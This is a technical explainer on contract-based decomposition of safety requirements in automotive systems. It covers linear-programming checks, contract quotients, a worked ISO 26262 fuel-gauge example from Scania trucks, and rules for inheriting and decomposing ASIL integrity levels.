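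*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) studies networks in which each component has a requirement on its own behaviour and makes assumptions about its neighbours. An arrow is drawn from one component to another if the first can violate what the second assumes about it. The paper proves that an argument using only the contracts can establish that the split is correct if and only if each component's requirement ensures what its neighbours assume about it and the arrows form no cycle. An assumption that a neighbour physically cannot violate produces no arrow, so it cannot contribute to a cycle.

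The other solution is induction over time steps. Each controller must keep its guarantee for one step longer than its assumptions have held. If all messages have been valid up to step *k*, both controllers then send valid messages at step *k* + 1, so all messages are valid if the first ones are. A controller can have this property if it computes each message from those of the previous cycle, but may not if it depends on a message sent at the same instant. Kanno and colleagues note the drawback that every controller has to meet this stricter condition, and they know of no method for constructing such controllers for temporal logic requirements in general.

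### Checking a split with linear programs

When contracts consist of linear inequalities, a computer can check a split by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest value of a linear expression within linear limits. The idea is to look for the worst possible violation. In the timing example, with *d*₁ and *d*₂ as the delays of the two stages, the computer maximises

*d*₁ + *d*₂ − 14, subject to 5 ≤ *d*₁ ≤ 8 and 5 ≤ *d*₂ ≤ 6.

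The maximum is 0, so the response is never late. If the second limit is 7, the maximum is 1, and the solver also returns the delays that cause it, 8 and 7 ms.

Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) used this technique in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, a study funded by the automotive supplier DENSO, to check whether a component satisfies a contract and whether one contract refines another. In their example, a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. They assumed that the gap had been large enough so far and used the program to compute the worst possible gap one time step later. That gap was still 0.2 metres larger than required, which proves by induction that the guarantee holds for a drive of any length. The method requires both the contracts and the model of the component to be linear.

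Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, extended the technique to splits in which one part feeds the next. The program checks three implications in order:

1. The assumptions of the whole imply those of the first part.
2. Together with the first part's guarantee, they imply the assumptions of the second part.
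3. Together with both parts' guarantees, they imply the guarantee of the whole.

The following car is split into a perception system, which measures the position and speed of the car in front, and a control system, which uses these measurements to drive. The perception contract allows a delay of up to 0.1 seconds and a bounded error, so the measured position is never more than some distance *δ* ahead of the true one. The control contract requires the gap to the measured position to be at least two seconds' driving distance plus *δ*, so the true gap is at least two seconds' driving distance. The worst violation was exactly 0 for all three implications, so the split is correct but leaves no margin.

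Under mild technical conditions, the split is correct if and only if no maximum is above 0. The number of linear programs grows in proportion to the number of inequalities. But the contracts must be linear inequalities between values at neighbouring time steps, and Sharf and colleagues leave mode-switching systems and feedback between the parts to future work.

### Computing the contract of a missing part

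Often some of the parts already exist, and the engineer wants to know what the remaining one has to do. The answer is an operation called the quotient. If the whole has the contract (*A*, *G*) and the existing part has (*A*₁, *G*₁), Incer and colleagues give the contract of the missing part as

(*A* ∩ *G*₁, (*G* ∩ *A*₁) ∪ ¬(*A* ∩ *G*₁)).

The missing part may assume whatever the whole assumes, and that the existing part satisfies its contract. It must ensure both the guarantee of the whole and the assumptions of the existing part. These terms form the least demanding contract that completes the system. For instance, given contracts for a vehicle and its powertrain, the quotient specifies exactly what the rest of the vehicle must do.

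In the timing example, the quotient shows why a range of 5 to 7 ms was too wide. The whole must respond in 10 to 14 ms, and the first stage takes 5 to 8 ms. If the second stage reacts only to *b*, its limits must hold whether the first stage took 5 ms or 8 ms. It must take at least 10 − 5 = 5 ms and at most 14 − 8 = 6 ms, so the original limits were the widest possible.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that computes compositions and quotients for contracts made of linear inequalities. The results contain only the variables at the outer interface, which keeps them readable. In one small example, a component accepts inputs up to 2 and never outputs more than its input. It feeds a second component that behaves the same way but accepts inputs only up to 1. Pacti computes that the pair accepts inputs up to 1 and never outputs more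 than its input. The user must specify which variables are inputs and which are outputs, and the tool returns an error if the assumptions of two components depend on each other's outputs.

In a larger example, a car must stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk. The contract for the whole system sets a minimum probability of safe behaviour, which depends on the distance *d* to the crosswalk (1 to 10 units). The contract for the controllers relates that probability to how reliably the car detects pedestrians. From these two contracts, Pacti derives a minimum detection rate, which is the larger of 1.02 − 0.063*d* and 0.6. At a distance of 1, the detector must recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians. The designers can compare this figure with the detector's results on a test set, but the less the test set resembles real crosswalks, the less reliable the comparison is.

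The first version of Pacti could not handle requirements in temporal logic. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends it to a fragment of temporal logic with three kinds of condition: those that hold at the start, those that always hold, and those that keep recurring. The paper applies the extension to a simplified emergency braking system, in which a supervisor chooses a speed based on the distance to an obstacle and the vehicle follows the command.

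The composition revealed a conflict that was not visible in either contract alone. When there is no warning, the supervisor may command a speed (in m/s) as low as a tenth of the distance to the obstacle (in metres). At 18 metres, it may command 1.8 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes at least 2 m/s when the car is moving. Pacti therefore added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning. Warnings start only at 15 metres, so the combined contract applies only if the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a stationary obstacle would normally pass through that range. In a real project, the engineers would have to change one of the components, for example by letting the vehicle accept lower speeds.

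The quotient gave a contract requiring the supervisor to command a speed, in metres per second, no greater than the measured distance to the obstacle, in metres, minus 1.5. This limit follows from two conditions: the car must stop at least 1 metre short of the obstacle's measured position after a one-second step, and it may exceed the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second. The existing supervisor already met this contract. Both computations together took about a second.

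In one series of tests, the tool took 0.06 seconds when it had two internal variables to remove, 27 seconds with six, and more than ten minutes with eight. Its results are sometimes stricter than necessary. Across 16,000 random checks, Narter and colleagues found no incorrect result, but the computed conditions on the environment matched the exact answer in only 35 per cent of the nontrivial cases. Each condition may look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The tool can also fail to confirm a refinement that does hold, so such a failure does not prove an error.

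### Choosing the parts and their limits

All these methods need contracts for at least some of the parts. Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019), in *Correct-by-construction*, start earlier, with only the contract for the whole and a designer's proposal for the architecture. The designer also supplies a mathematical function for each part, in which some parameters may still be uncertain. The method then looks for a range for every variable, between two bounds:

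- The range must include every value that can occur in operation. Reachability analysis, which computes all the values that a system can reach from given starting conditions, provides this lower bound.
- The range must not exceed what suppliers can build, which provides the upper bound.

For instance, if a sensor's output can vary from 0.5 to 4.5 volts and the available converters accept 0 to 6 volts, the converter's contract must specify an input range that includes 0.5 to 4.5 volts and lies within 0 to 6 volts. Every output that one part's contract allows must also be an acceptable input for the next part. Sun and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, suppliers can refine their contracts independently and the parts will still fit together. The reachability tool they chose overestimates the range of values that can occur, so a component may have to meet stricter requirements than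 the vehicle needs.

Choosing how to divide a system involves a trade-off, which Kanno and colleagues measured on a simulated ring of twelve pumps, each filling its own tank and a neighbour's. Pumps in the same group plan together, but each group must prepare for anything its neighbours might do within the contracts. With twelve separate pumps, or three groups of four, some groups could not guarantee their required water levels. Two groups of six succeeded, but planning took up to 27 seconds per group, and a single group of twelve needed 162 seconds. Four unequal groups worked best, succeeding in about 5 seconds. The researchers had placed the boundaries so that only pumps with loose requirements were exposed to another group.

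## Worked example: a truck fuel gauge from safety goal to code

Scania's trucks contain a larger system of the same kind as the level meter. In *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262* (2013), Westman and Nyberg wrote contracts for this system, from the safety goal down to individual components of the C code that Scania installs in its vehicles.

A fuel gauge is safety-critical in a truck because the power steering depends on the engine. Dardar, Gallina and colleagues, who worked on the same system, point out in *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262* that a false fuel level can lead to the engine stopping and the power steering failing, which makes a heavy truck almost impossible to steer. As with the level meter, the dangerous error is a reading that is too high. The first edition of ISO 26262 covered only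 passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, but Scania expected the standard to extend to trucks, as it did in 2018.

To protect the product, Westman and Nyberg changed the names and the architecture, and altered or left out some values, including the voltage limits. They kept the original complexity. The example covers one variant of the system, with the ignition on. It specifies requirements for the code but does not prove that the code meets them.

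### Three control units and a Kalman filter

Three electronic control units share the work and exchange messages over a controller area network (CAN) bus, a shared data connection between the vehicle's computers.

- The engine management system estimates how much fuel the engine is burning and sends this fuel rate in a message called FuelEconomy.
- The coordinator reads the position of a float in the tank, combines it with the fuel rate, and sends an estimate of the fuel level in a message called DashDisplay.
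- The instrument cluster receives the estimate and moves the gauge.

The float alone is a poor guide because fuel sloshes while the truck is moving. The fuel rate alone shows how fast the level is falling, but not what the level is. The coordinator therefore combines the two in a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from imperfect measurements. Wallebäck (2008), in *Fuel Level Estimation for Heavy Vehicles Using a Kalman Filter*, tested such a filter on a Scania truck when production vehicles still used a simpler one. At each time step, the filter computes

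new estimate = old estimate − fuel burned + *K* × (sensor reading − old estimate).

The gain *K* determines how strongly the sensor reading corrects the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 300 litres, the engine burns 0.5 litres, and sloshing pushes the sensor reading up to 312 litres. With a gain of 0.02, the new estimate is 300 − 0.5 + 0.02 × 12 = 299.74 litres, so the false reading raises it by only 0.24 litres.

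On a 4.8-hour drive, the output of Wallebäck's filter varied about half as much as the simpler filter's. However, a small gain also slows justified corrections, so the filter could take about 20 minutes to reach the new level if the driver refuelled without switching the truck off. Wallebäck therefore added a detector that restarts the filter if the sensor reading rises by five steps while the truck is standing still.

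### The safety goal and its five assumptions

The safety goal for the gauge is:

*While the parking brake is off, the gauge shows less than the actual fuel volume, or it shows a value below 0 per cent.*

A reading below 0 per cent indicates a fault. The safety goal does not apply while the parking brake is on, because Westman and Nyberg treat a parked truck as safe.

The item in this example is the coordinator. It controls neither the tank nor the gauge, so it can meet the safety goal only if other parts of the system also work correctly. Its contract has five assumptions, each with an owner.

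| Assumption | Owner |
|---|---|
| While the parking brake is off, the fuel volume changes only by the amount that the engine injects. | Driver |
| The position of the float is within ±10% of the actual fuel volume. | Fuel tank |
| The fuel rate in the message is within ±1% of the true rate, or it has the error value, or the message is more than 0.3 seconds late. | Engine management system |
| While the parking brake is off, the gauge shows a value below 0 per cent if the level signal has the error value. | Instrument cluster |
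| While the parking brake is off, the gauge corresponds to the level signal if the signal does not have the error value. | Instrument cluster |

The driver fulfils the first assumption by not refuelling while the parking brake is off. The second is that the fuel sensor is installed correctly. The error value is 0xFE, or 254 in decimal. Wallebäck gives the resolution of the level signal as 0.4 percentage points. If the signal counts up from 0 in these steps, a full tank is 250, and no real level reaches 254. The fourth assumption is needed because an instrument cluster that failed to recognise the error value would read it as 101.6 per cent and show a full tank.

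The table paraphrases the first assumption. The original equates the injected fuel (in litres per hour) with the derivative of the fuel volume (in per cent). The units do not match, and the sign is wrong because the volume falls as the engine injects fuel. The intended meaning is easy to guess, but the equation as written would not work in a computer-checked proof.

### Proving the top step by cases

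The coordinator's fuel estimator, the program that contains the Kalman filter, has a functional safety requirement similar to the goal:

*While the parking brake is off, the level signal is less than the actual fuel volume, or it has the error value.*

Let *f* be the actual fuel volume, *s* the level signal and *g* the gauge reading. To show that the estimator's requirement is enough for the safety goal, suppose the parking brake is off. There are two cases:

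1. The level signal has the error value. The instrument cluster then shows a value below 0 per cent, so *g* < 0 and the goal holds.
2. The level signal does not have the error value. The estimator's requirement then gives *s* < *f*. The gauge corresponds to the signal, so *g* = *s* if "corresponds to" means "equals". Hence *g* < *f*, and the goal holds.

If the parking brake is on, there is nothing to prove. The proof uses only the estimator's requirement and the two assumptions about the instrument cluster. The assumptions about the driver, the tank and the engine management system are needed one level down, where the estimator has to produce a signal less than the fuel volume.

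A correct split also requires that the estimator's eight assumptions hold. Three are the assumptions about the driver, the tank and the engine management system, which the estimator takes over unchanged. The other five concern the software that supplies its inputs and sends its output, and each is identical to a requirement on one of those components. A reviewer can therefore compare the wording to confirm that every assumption has an owner.

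### From the estimator down to a voltage check

The coordinator's software has three layers. The application layer contains the estimator. The middleware translates sensor readings and CAN messages into values for the application, and translates the application's results back into messages. The basic software operates the hardware. Westman and Nyberg specify the safety goal and 16 lower requirements on nine software components. One branch leads from the estimator to the voltage from the fuel sensor.

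| Component | Requirement | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel estimator (application) | While the parking brake is off, the level signal is less than the fuel volume or has the error value. | Sensor reader, among others |
| Sensor reader (middleware) | The sensor value corresponds to the position of the float, or its status is "error". | Converter driver, fuel sensor |
| Converter driver (basic software) | The measured voltage corresponds to the voltage at the input pin. | Channel driver, converter hardware |
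| Channel driver (basic software) | The measuring channels switch on and off on command. | – |

The sensor reader's requirement relates a physical position to a program variable, so Westman and Nyberg class it as a technical safety requirement. They split it into two software safety requirements, which mention only program variables. Every 20 milliseconds, the sensor reader has to do one of two things:

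- If the measured voltage is between 200 and 3,000 millivolts, it looks up the corresponding level in a table.
- If the voltage is outside this range, it sets the status to "error".

The sensor reader's contract assumes that the fuel sensor delivers either the correct voltage for the position of the float or a voltage outside the range. The technical requirement holds in both cases, because the table gives the correct level for a correct voltage, and the status becomes "error" for a voltage outside the range.

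The sensor in Wallebäck's truck shows why the range check matters. It delivered about 270 millivolts for a full tank and 3,940 for a nearly empty one, so it would need a higher upper limit than the one in the example. A short circuit to ground would bring the voltage close to 0. Without a range check, a program that looked up the nearest table entry would then report a full tank, even if the tank were nearly empty. A broken wire would be a nuisance but not a hazard, because it would raise the voltage to 5 volts and the same program would report an empty tank.

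The measured voltage can differ from the voltage at the pin by up to 20 millivolts, the converter tolerance that Wallebäck gives. If a faulty sensor delivers 190 millivolts, the voltage is outside the valid range, so the sensor still fulfils its assumption. But the converter may report 210 millivolts, which the sensor reader then accepts as a valid level. To prevent this, the designers could narrow the range that the software accepts to between 220 and 2,980 millivolts, although some correct readings near the limits would then count as errors.

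The printed requirements also contain mistakes. In the requirement for valid voltages, the second inequality sign is reversed, so the requirement as written applies only from 3,000 millivolts upwards, and no requirement covers voltages between 200 and 3,000. The requirement also uses two names for the measured voltage. In another branch, the component that receives CAN messages has a requirement about DashDisplay, the outgoing message, but the explanation refers to FuelEconomy. Software that checks variable names could find the inconsistent name, and translating the requirement into logic would expose the reversed sign. The wrong message name is harder to find automatically because DashDisplay is a valid name.

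All the software also assumes that every main function runs every 20 milliseconds and that no component reads or writes a variable except as the architecture shows. The example makes no one responsible for ensuring either, but in a real project someone would have to be responsible for scheduling the programs and preventing one from overwriting another's data.

### A late message and a wrongly installed sensor

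The contracts make it possible to follow a fault through the system. Suppose first that the fuel-rate message is late:

1. The message is more than 0.3 seconds late. The engine management system has not violated its requirement, which allows for this.
2. The middleware component that decodes incoming messages sets the status of the fuel rate to "error".
3. The estimator still has to send either a level below the actual fuel volume or the error value. The example doesn't specify which. It could continue with the float alone, but suppose that it sets the status of its estimate to "error".
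4. The middleware component that encodes outgoing messages sends the error value in DashDisplay, which it transmits once a second.
5. The instrument cluster moves the gauge below 0 per cent.

If each of the three software components takes up to 20 milliseconds to react and the outgoing message has just missed its scheduled send time, the error value leaves the coordinator after about 1.4 seconds. Until then, the gauge shows an old fuel level. A truck that burns 30 litres an hour uses about 0.01 litres in that time, so the delay is harmless here, though it would not be in a braking system.

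Suppose someone installs the fuel sensor wrongly, so that the float's position is 25 percentage points too high. The tank is 20 per cent full, but the float is at 45 per cent. The sensor delivers the correct voltage for 45 per cent, which is within the permitted range. The sensor reader reports 45 per cent, and its requirement holds because it concerns the float's position, not the amount of fuel. The estimator starts from this value and cannot correct it using the fuel rate, which shows only how quickly the level is changing. The gauge shows about 45 per cent, and the driver may run out of fuel while it still shows a quarter of a tank.

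The truck has violated its safety goal even though every software component satisfies its contract. The broken assumption concerns the float and is assigned to the fuel tank. Westman and Nyberg state that the coordinator cannot guarantee the goal if the sensor is installed incorrectly. The engineers would have to prevent this error in the factory, for instance with a mounting that fits only one way or a test with a known amount of fuel.

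### How large a margin the gauge needs

The proof of the top step treated "corresponds to" as "equals". Westman and Nyberg define it as approximately equal, for example when two variables differ in type or one is slightly delayed, and they give no limit for the difference. Under this definition, the second case of the proof fails. Suppose the tank is 40 per cent full, the level signal is 39.6 per cent and the gauge shows 40.2 per cent. The estimator meets its requirement because 39.6 is less than 40, and the instrument cluster meets its own because 40.2 is approximately 39.6. But the gauge shows more fuel than the tank contains, which violates the safety goal.

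The remedy is to give "corresponds to" a numerical limit and make the estimator leave a margin. Suppose that the gauge is accurate to within 1 percentage point. Rounding the level signal to the nearest 0.4 points adds an error of up to 0.2 points. If ±10% means percentage points, the float may also be up to 10 points too high. The estimate must therefore be lower than the float's position by more than

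10 + 0.2 + 1 = 11.2 percentage points.

When the float is at 40 per cent, the estimate must be below 28.8 per cent, even though the tank may be half full. If the float drops to 11.2 per cent, the estimate must be below 0, even though a 600-litre tank may still contain 127 litres. Few drivers would accept such a gauge, so the designers would probably look for a more accurate sensor.

The result depends on whether ±10% means 10 percentage points or 10 per cent of the actual volume, which the example doesn't specify. If the float is at 10 per cent, the tank could be empty with percentage points, but must be at least 9.1 per cent full if the tolerance is relative to the actual volume. The difference is greatest near the bottom of the tank, where accuracy matters most.

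The Kalman filter does not remove the need for a margin. It averages out errors that vary around zero, such as those from sloshing. But the assumption about the float also allows a constant error of +10 points, which would make the estimate settle about 10 points too high. Wallebäck designed the filter for random errors that average zero, whereas the float assumption sets a fixed limit on the error. A contract for the estimator would have to include both assumptions if its guarantee depended on the averaging.

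### How well the assumptions fit a real truck

Wallebäck's measurements suggest that the assumption about the float often fails for short periods. The sensor had at most 25 steps, and sloshing could move the reading by up to four of them. If the steps are equal, that is 16 per cent of the sensor's range. On a 16 per cent slope with little fuel in the tank, the sensor read 0 per cent. Reading too low is safe, but the float could just as easily read too high if the fuel ran towards it. The assumption would be more realistic if it limited the average error over several minutes.

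The assumption about the fuel rate may also be too optimistic. Engineers at Scania told Wallebäck that the momentary error was around ±10%, not ±1%, although the estimate may have improved by 2013. This error matters much less than the float error. At 30 litres an hour, a 10% error is 3 litres an hour. If the filter takes about 20 minutes to correct a wrong level, the estimated fuel level is off by roughly 1 litre at most, compared with 60 litres for a float error of 10 percentage points in a 600-litre tank.

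The cab heater also takes fuel from the tank, so the assumption that the volume changes only through injection fails whenever the heater is on. Wallebäck found that the largest heater accounted for about 5 per cent of consumption in normal driving and 42 per cent when the engine was idling. The driver is responsible for meeting the assumption, but has no reason to think that switching on the heater affects a safety contract. It would make more sense to add the heater's consumption to the fuel rate, as Wallebäck did.

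A more serious gap is that the assumption about the fuel volume applies only while the parking brake is off. Suppose someone drains half the tank while the truck is parked with the ignition on, and the driver then releases the brake. All five assumptions may hold at that point, so the gauge has to be right immediately. A slow filter would still be close to the old level, and the estimator would violate its contract. Wallebäck's detector would not help, because it reacts only to a rising level.

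### What the safety goal permits

A gauge that always shows a value below 0 per cent meets the safety goal. An estimator that sends only the error value also meets its functional safety requirement, and it needs neither a sensor nor a filter. Safety requirements usually limit the harm a system can do and leave its usefulness to other requirements. Here, however, usefulness affects safety, because drivers would soon ignore a gauge that always indicated a fault and would be more likely to run out of fuel.

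The engineers therefore need a second requirement, for example that the gauge reading is within a certain distance of the actual level when there is no fault. Palmskog and colleagues' fuel-display formula requires the displayed value to match a recent level to within a tolerance, which rules out a gauge that always reads below zero. But the formula also allows the gauge to read slightly too high, so it does not replace the safety goal.

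The goal also refers to all the fuel in the tank, but the engine can use only the fuel that the pump can reach. Wallebäck describes how engineers use test drives in difficult terrain to find the minimum fuel level at which the vehicle can still draw fuel. Suppose this level is 4 per cent. If the tank holds 3.5 per cent and the gauge shows 3 per cent, the safety goal is met, but the engine may stop on a rough road. Defining the fuel volume as the usable volume would solve this problem.

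The example also omits the low-fuel warning. According to Dardar and colleagues, the real system has a lamp that must light up when the fuel falls below a set level. If it fails, the truck may stop suddenly in heavy traffic. The safety goal in the example holds whether or not the lamp works, so the warning needs its own safety goal.

### A simpler graph of the same system

The same two researchers later published a contract structure for a simplified version of the requirements, using it as the main example for a specification tool. It differs from the 2013 version in several ways.

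| | 2013 example | Later graph |
|---|---|---|
| Component at the top | Coordinator | Whole fuel display system, including the tank and the gauge |
| Top requirement | While the parking brake is off, the gauge shows less than the fuel volume, or a value below 0 per cent | The gauge shows no more than the fuel volume |
| Below the fuel estimator | Eight software components, as well as hardware | One platform, which combines hardware and supporting software |

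When the whole display system is the top-level element, the tank, the engine management system and the instrument cluster become components with their own requirements. These requirements have "Assumption of" links to the coordinator's requirement. The driver is not a component, so no component in the graph is responsible for ensuring that the truck is refuelled only when parked.

Leaving out "or a value below 0 per cent" changes nothing, because any value below 0 is less than the fuel volume, which cannot be negative. Changing "less than" to "no more than" matters only when the indicated value equals the fuel volume. The change adds no margin, since the gauge still only has to correspond to the coordinator's estimate. A gauge that always shows a negative value still meets the top requirement.

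The simpler graph is easier to survey, but it no longer shows how the voltage check turns a short circuit into an error value, so an engineer tracing that fault needs the detailed version. *Automated Fault Tree Generation from Requirement Structures* (Andersson, 2015) used a contract structure for the fuel display to work out which combinations of faults can violate its safety goal, and had to add information about how each fault spreads. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat) applied a related method from aviation to the same Scania system. The method records what each block of the design depends on and guarantees, and matches each block's dependencies with other blocks' guarantees, so that engineers can find the parts of a safety case that a design change affects.

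## Assigning integrity levels to the parts

A correct split shows that a system meets its safety goal if every part meets its requirement, but engineers also need to know how rigorously to develop each part. That depends on the ASIL of the part's requirement. Under Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), a requirement inherits the ASIL of the requirement it serves by default, but ASIL decomposition can lower that level if two sufficiently independent parts can each fulfil the requirement alone.

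### Inheritance

A requirement that serves several others receives the highest of their levels, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. For example, if a speed signal serves a display requirement at ASIL A and a braking requirement at ASIL C, the requirement on the signal needs ASIL C.

Dividing a task among several parts does not lower the integrity level. If the overall requirement in the earlier timing example has ASIL D, so does the requirement on each stage, because a failure of either stage is enough to violate the overall requirement.

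### Decomposition

For an ordinary split of a requirement *R* into *R*₁ and *R*₂, the two requirements only have to be sufficient together:

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ⊆ *R*.

For a decomposition, ISO requires each of them to fulfil the original requirement by itself:

*R*₁ ⊆ *R* and *R*₂ ⊆ *R*.

The system can then violate *R* only if both parts fail. ISO permits the following combinations, as well as any with higher levels.

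| Original level | Permitted decompositions |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal, so B(D) means that engineers develop the part to level B for a goal at level D. The table is easier to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because the two new levels then always add up to the original one.

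Engineers may decompose a requirement more than once. For example, after splitting a goal at level D into C(D) and A(D), they can split C(D) into B(D) and A(D), which leaves three parts at B(D), A(D) and A(D). The D in brackets stays the same.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to decompose a requirement: a part may be too complex to develop at a high integrity level, doing so may cost too much, or an existing part may not have been developed under ISO 26262. A common solution is to add a simple safety mechanism that monitors the complex function. ISO recommends giving the higher integrity level to the mechanism, which is usually smaller and less complex.

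*The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262* (Ward and Crozier, 2012) argues that "requirements decomposition" would be a more appropriate name for the technique. The Japanese consultancy FS Micro relays an example from the paper that shows why. An engineer splits the steering requirement for a car with four-wheel steering into one for the front wheels and one for the rear. If the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on course, so the rear-wheel requirement does not fulfil the original one. Both pairs of wheels also depend on the same control unit. The engineer has divided the hardware without creating redundancy, so both requirements keep the original level.

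### Integrity levels in a contract structure

*Extending Contract theory with Safety Integrity Levels* (Westman and Nyberg, 2015) adds rules for inheriting and decomposing integrity levels to contract theory. It introduces the contract structure as the basis for both. The levels have to ensure that if every part fulfills its own requirement reliably enough, the system fulfills the top-level requirement reliably enough.

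Without decomposition, a requirement must have an integrity level at least as high as that of any requirement it helps to fulfil. In Scania's fuel display system, for instance, the coordinator's requirement must not have a lower level than the requirement on the whole system. Scania's specification tool can check this even for requirements written in free text, because the check uses only the levels and the links between requirements.

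A guarantee is only as dependable as its assumptions, so a requirement used as an assumption needs at least the same integrity level as the guarantee, unless a decomposition lowers the required level.

An engineer who follows only "Fulfills" links could easily overlook parts that need an ASIL. In the level meter system, the battery's requirement has no such link, but the requirement on the whole system depends on the battery through the slider and the meter. If the system's requirement has ASIL B, the battery's requirement needs ASIL B too.

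### Two sensing channels and a comparator

An invented version of the power steering system shows how the two rules work together. Two channels measure the driver's steering effort in newton metres (Nm). A comparator passes the signal from channel 1 to the motor control if the two signals differ by at most 0.4 Nm, and otherwise switches the motor off.

| Part | Requirement | Relies on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
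| Whole system | The motor control uses a value within 0.6 Nm of the true effort, or the motor is off. | – | D |
| Comparator | It passes on signal 1 if the signals differ by at most 0.4 Nm, and otherwise switches the motor off. | – | D |
| Pair of channels | At least one signal is within 0.2 Nm of the true effort. | – | D |
| Channel 1 | Signal 1 is within 0.2 Nm of the true effort. | Supply 1 | B(D) |
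| Channel 2 | Signal 2 is within 0.2 Nm of the true effort. | Supply 2 | B(D) |
| Supply 1 | Channel 1 receives 4.9 to 5.1 volts. | – | B(D) |
| Supply 2 | Channel 2 receives 4.9 to 5.1 volts. | – | B(D) |

The requirement on the whole system follows from those on the comparator and the pair of channels:

1. If signal 1 is within 0.2 Nm of the true effort, the comparator either passes on a good value or switches the motor off.
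2. If only signal 2 is within 0.2 Nm, the comparator passes on signal 1 only if it is within 0.4 Nm of signal 2. Signal 1 is then at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 Nm from the true effort.

The system needs both the comparator and the pair of channels, so both requirements inherit ASIL D. The comparator has no substitute, and ISO says that decomposition generally does not apply to elements that select or switch between channels.

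Either channel alone can fulfil the requirement on the pair, so if the channels are sufficiently independent, engineers can decompose it into an ASIL B(D) requirement on each channel. Each power supply serves only one channel and inherits that channel's level.

The example works because switching the motor off is safe, since the driver can still steer with more effort. The comparator can detect that the signals disagree, but not which one is right. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault, whereas the standard mainly addresses functions that can switch off. Where switching off does not prevent the violation, ISO also requires engineers to show that the redundant parts are adequately available. An automated car might need a third channel so that two matching signals could outvote a faulty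 one.

### A shared power supply

Suppose the designers save money by connecting both channels to supply 1, which stays at B(D). Every link still appears correct, because the supply and both channels that rely on it have level B.

The assignment is nevertheless invalid, because a single fault in the supply, which is developed to level B, can violate a requirement at level D. As in the first steering example, the fault can shift both signals equally. If it raises the voltage to 6 volts and the signals are proportional to the voltage, each channel reads 6 Nm when the true effort is 5 Nm, and the motor control uses a value that is 1 Nm too high.

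An engineer can find such a problem by listing every requirement that each channel relies on, directly or through other requirements. Violating a requirement that appears on both lists could defeat both channels at once, so that requirement needs the level that applied before the decomposition. In this case, the shared supply needs ASIL D.

The designers could also restore the separate supplies, or add an ASIL D voltage monitor that switches the motor off when the voltage leaves the permitted range. ISO accepts a common cause of failure if it leads to a safe state. If the designers cannot show sufficient independence, both channels inherit ASIL D, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) also explains for automated driving. The shared supply then inherits that level from the channels.

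### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Comparing the two lists reveals a shared assumption only if both contracts state it. Suppose both sensors become inaccurate above 85 °C, but neither contract mentions temperature. The contract structure then contains no requirement on temperature, and the two channels look independent. Strictly speaking, neither sensor satisfies its contract, which promises an accurate signal at any temperature. But engineers who test only at room temperature will not notice the violation.

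Identical parts have a similar problem. If both channels run the same program, they share its programming errors, and neither contract is likely to contain the assumption that it has none. ISO therefore says that duplicating a device or program is generally not enough to lower the ASIL. Engineers can reduce the risk by making the channels different, for example with sensors that use different physical principles. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on verifying, while the system is running, that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, so that engineers can add new parts to the system.

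Software components also share processors and memory. In the fuel gauge example, Westman and Nyberg covered this sharing with a single global assumption. If that assumption were a requirement in a contract structure, it would be linked to every software requirement that relies on it and would need the highest integrity level among them. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) describes how integrity levels restrict which functions can run together and which memory they can use. These restrictions matter most when a control unit's processor cores and memory regions have different safety properties.

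Because contracts can omit such dependencies, engineers also need a separate analysis of dependent failures, which are failures that are not statistically independent. These include a single cause that disables two parts and a failure in one part that causes a failure in another. The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) added guidance on this analysis, and an annex in Part 9 provides a framework for identifying dependent failures. Engineers can add the findings to the contracts as explicit assumptions.

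### Heat and installation position

The position of a part in the vehicle can create a dependency that no circuit diagram shows. Two sensors with separate supplies and different software may still fail together if both are next to the same hot component. Baumgart (2013), in *A Contract-Based Installation Methodology for Safety-Related Automotive Systems*, extends contracts to cover such cases. The method has five steps:

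1. For each part, engineers specify how it affects physical factors such as temperature, and how those factors can make it fail.
2. They apply these conditions to a geometric model of the vehicle to find the areas where interference is possible.
3. They compare these areas with the space that each part occupies, which reveals possible dependent failures.
4. They analyse the causes of these failures to assess whether they could violate a safety requirement.
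5. They compensate for any violation that is unacceptable.

Suppose a motor can heat everything within 10 centimetres to more than 85 °C. If the two steering sensors are 6 and 8 centimetres away, the motor could disable both at once. If one sensor is 15 centimetres away, the motor can disable only the other. The designers could therefore move a sensor or install a heat shield.

Baumgart tried the method on an electric power steering system. The method makes assumptions about heat and position explicit, so engineers no longer have to notice each conflict themselves. But they still have to decide which physical factors to include. If the model covers only heat, they will not learn from it that water can reach both sensors.

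### Rigour of development and failure rates

Decomposition lowers the rigour that ISO requires against systematic defects, but does not change the requirements for random hardware failures. FS Micro gives the example of a microcontroller with a requirement at QM(D). Ordinary quality management is enough for systematic defects, so no software safety requirement remains, but the targets for random hardware failures are still those for ASIL D.

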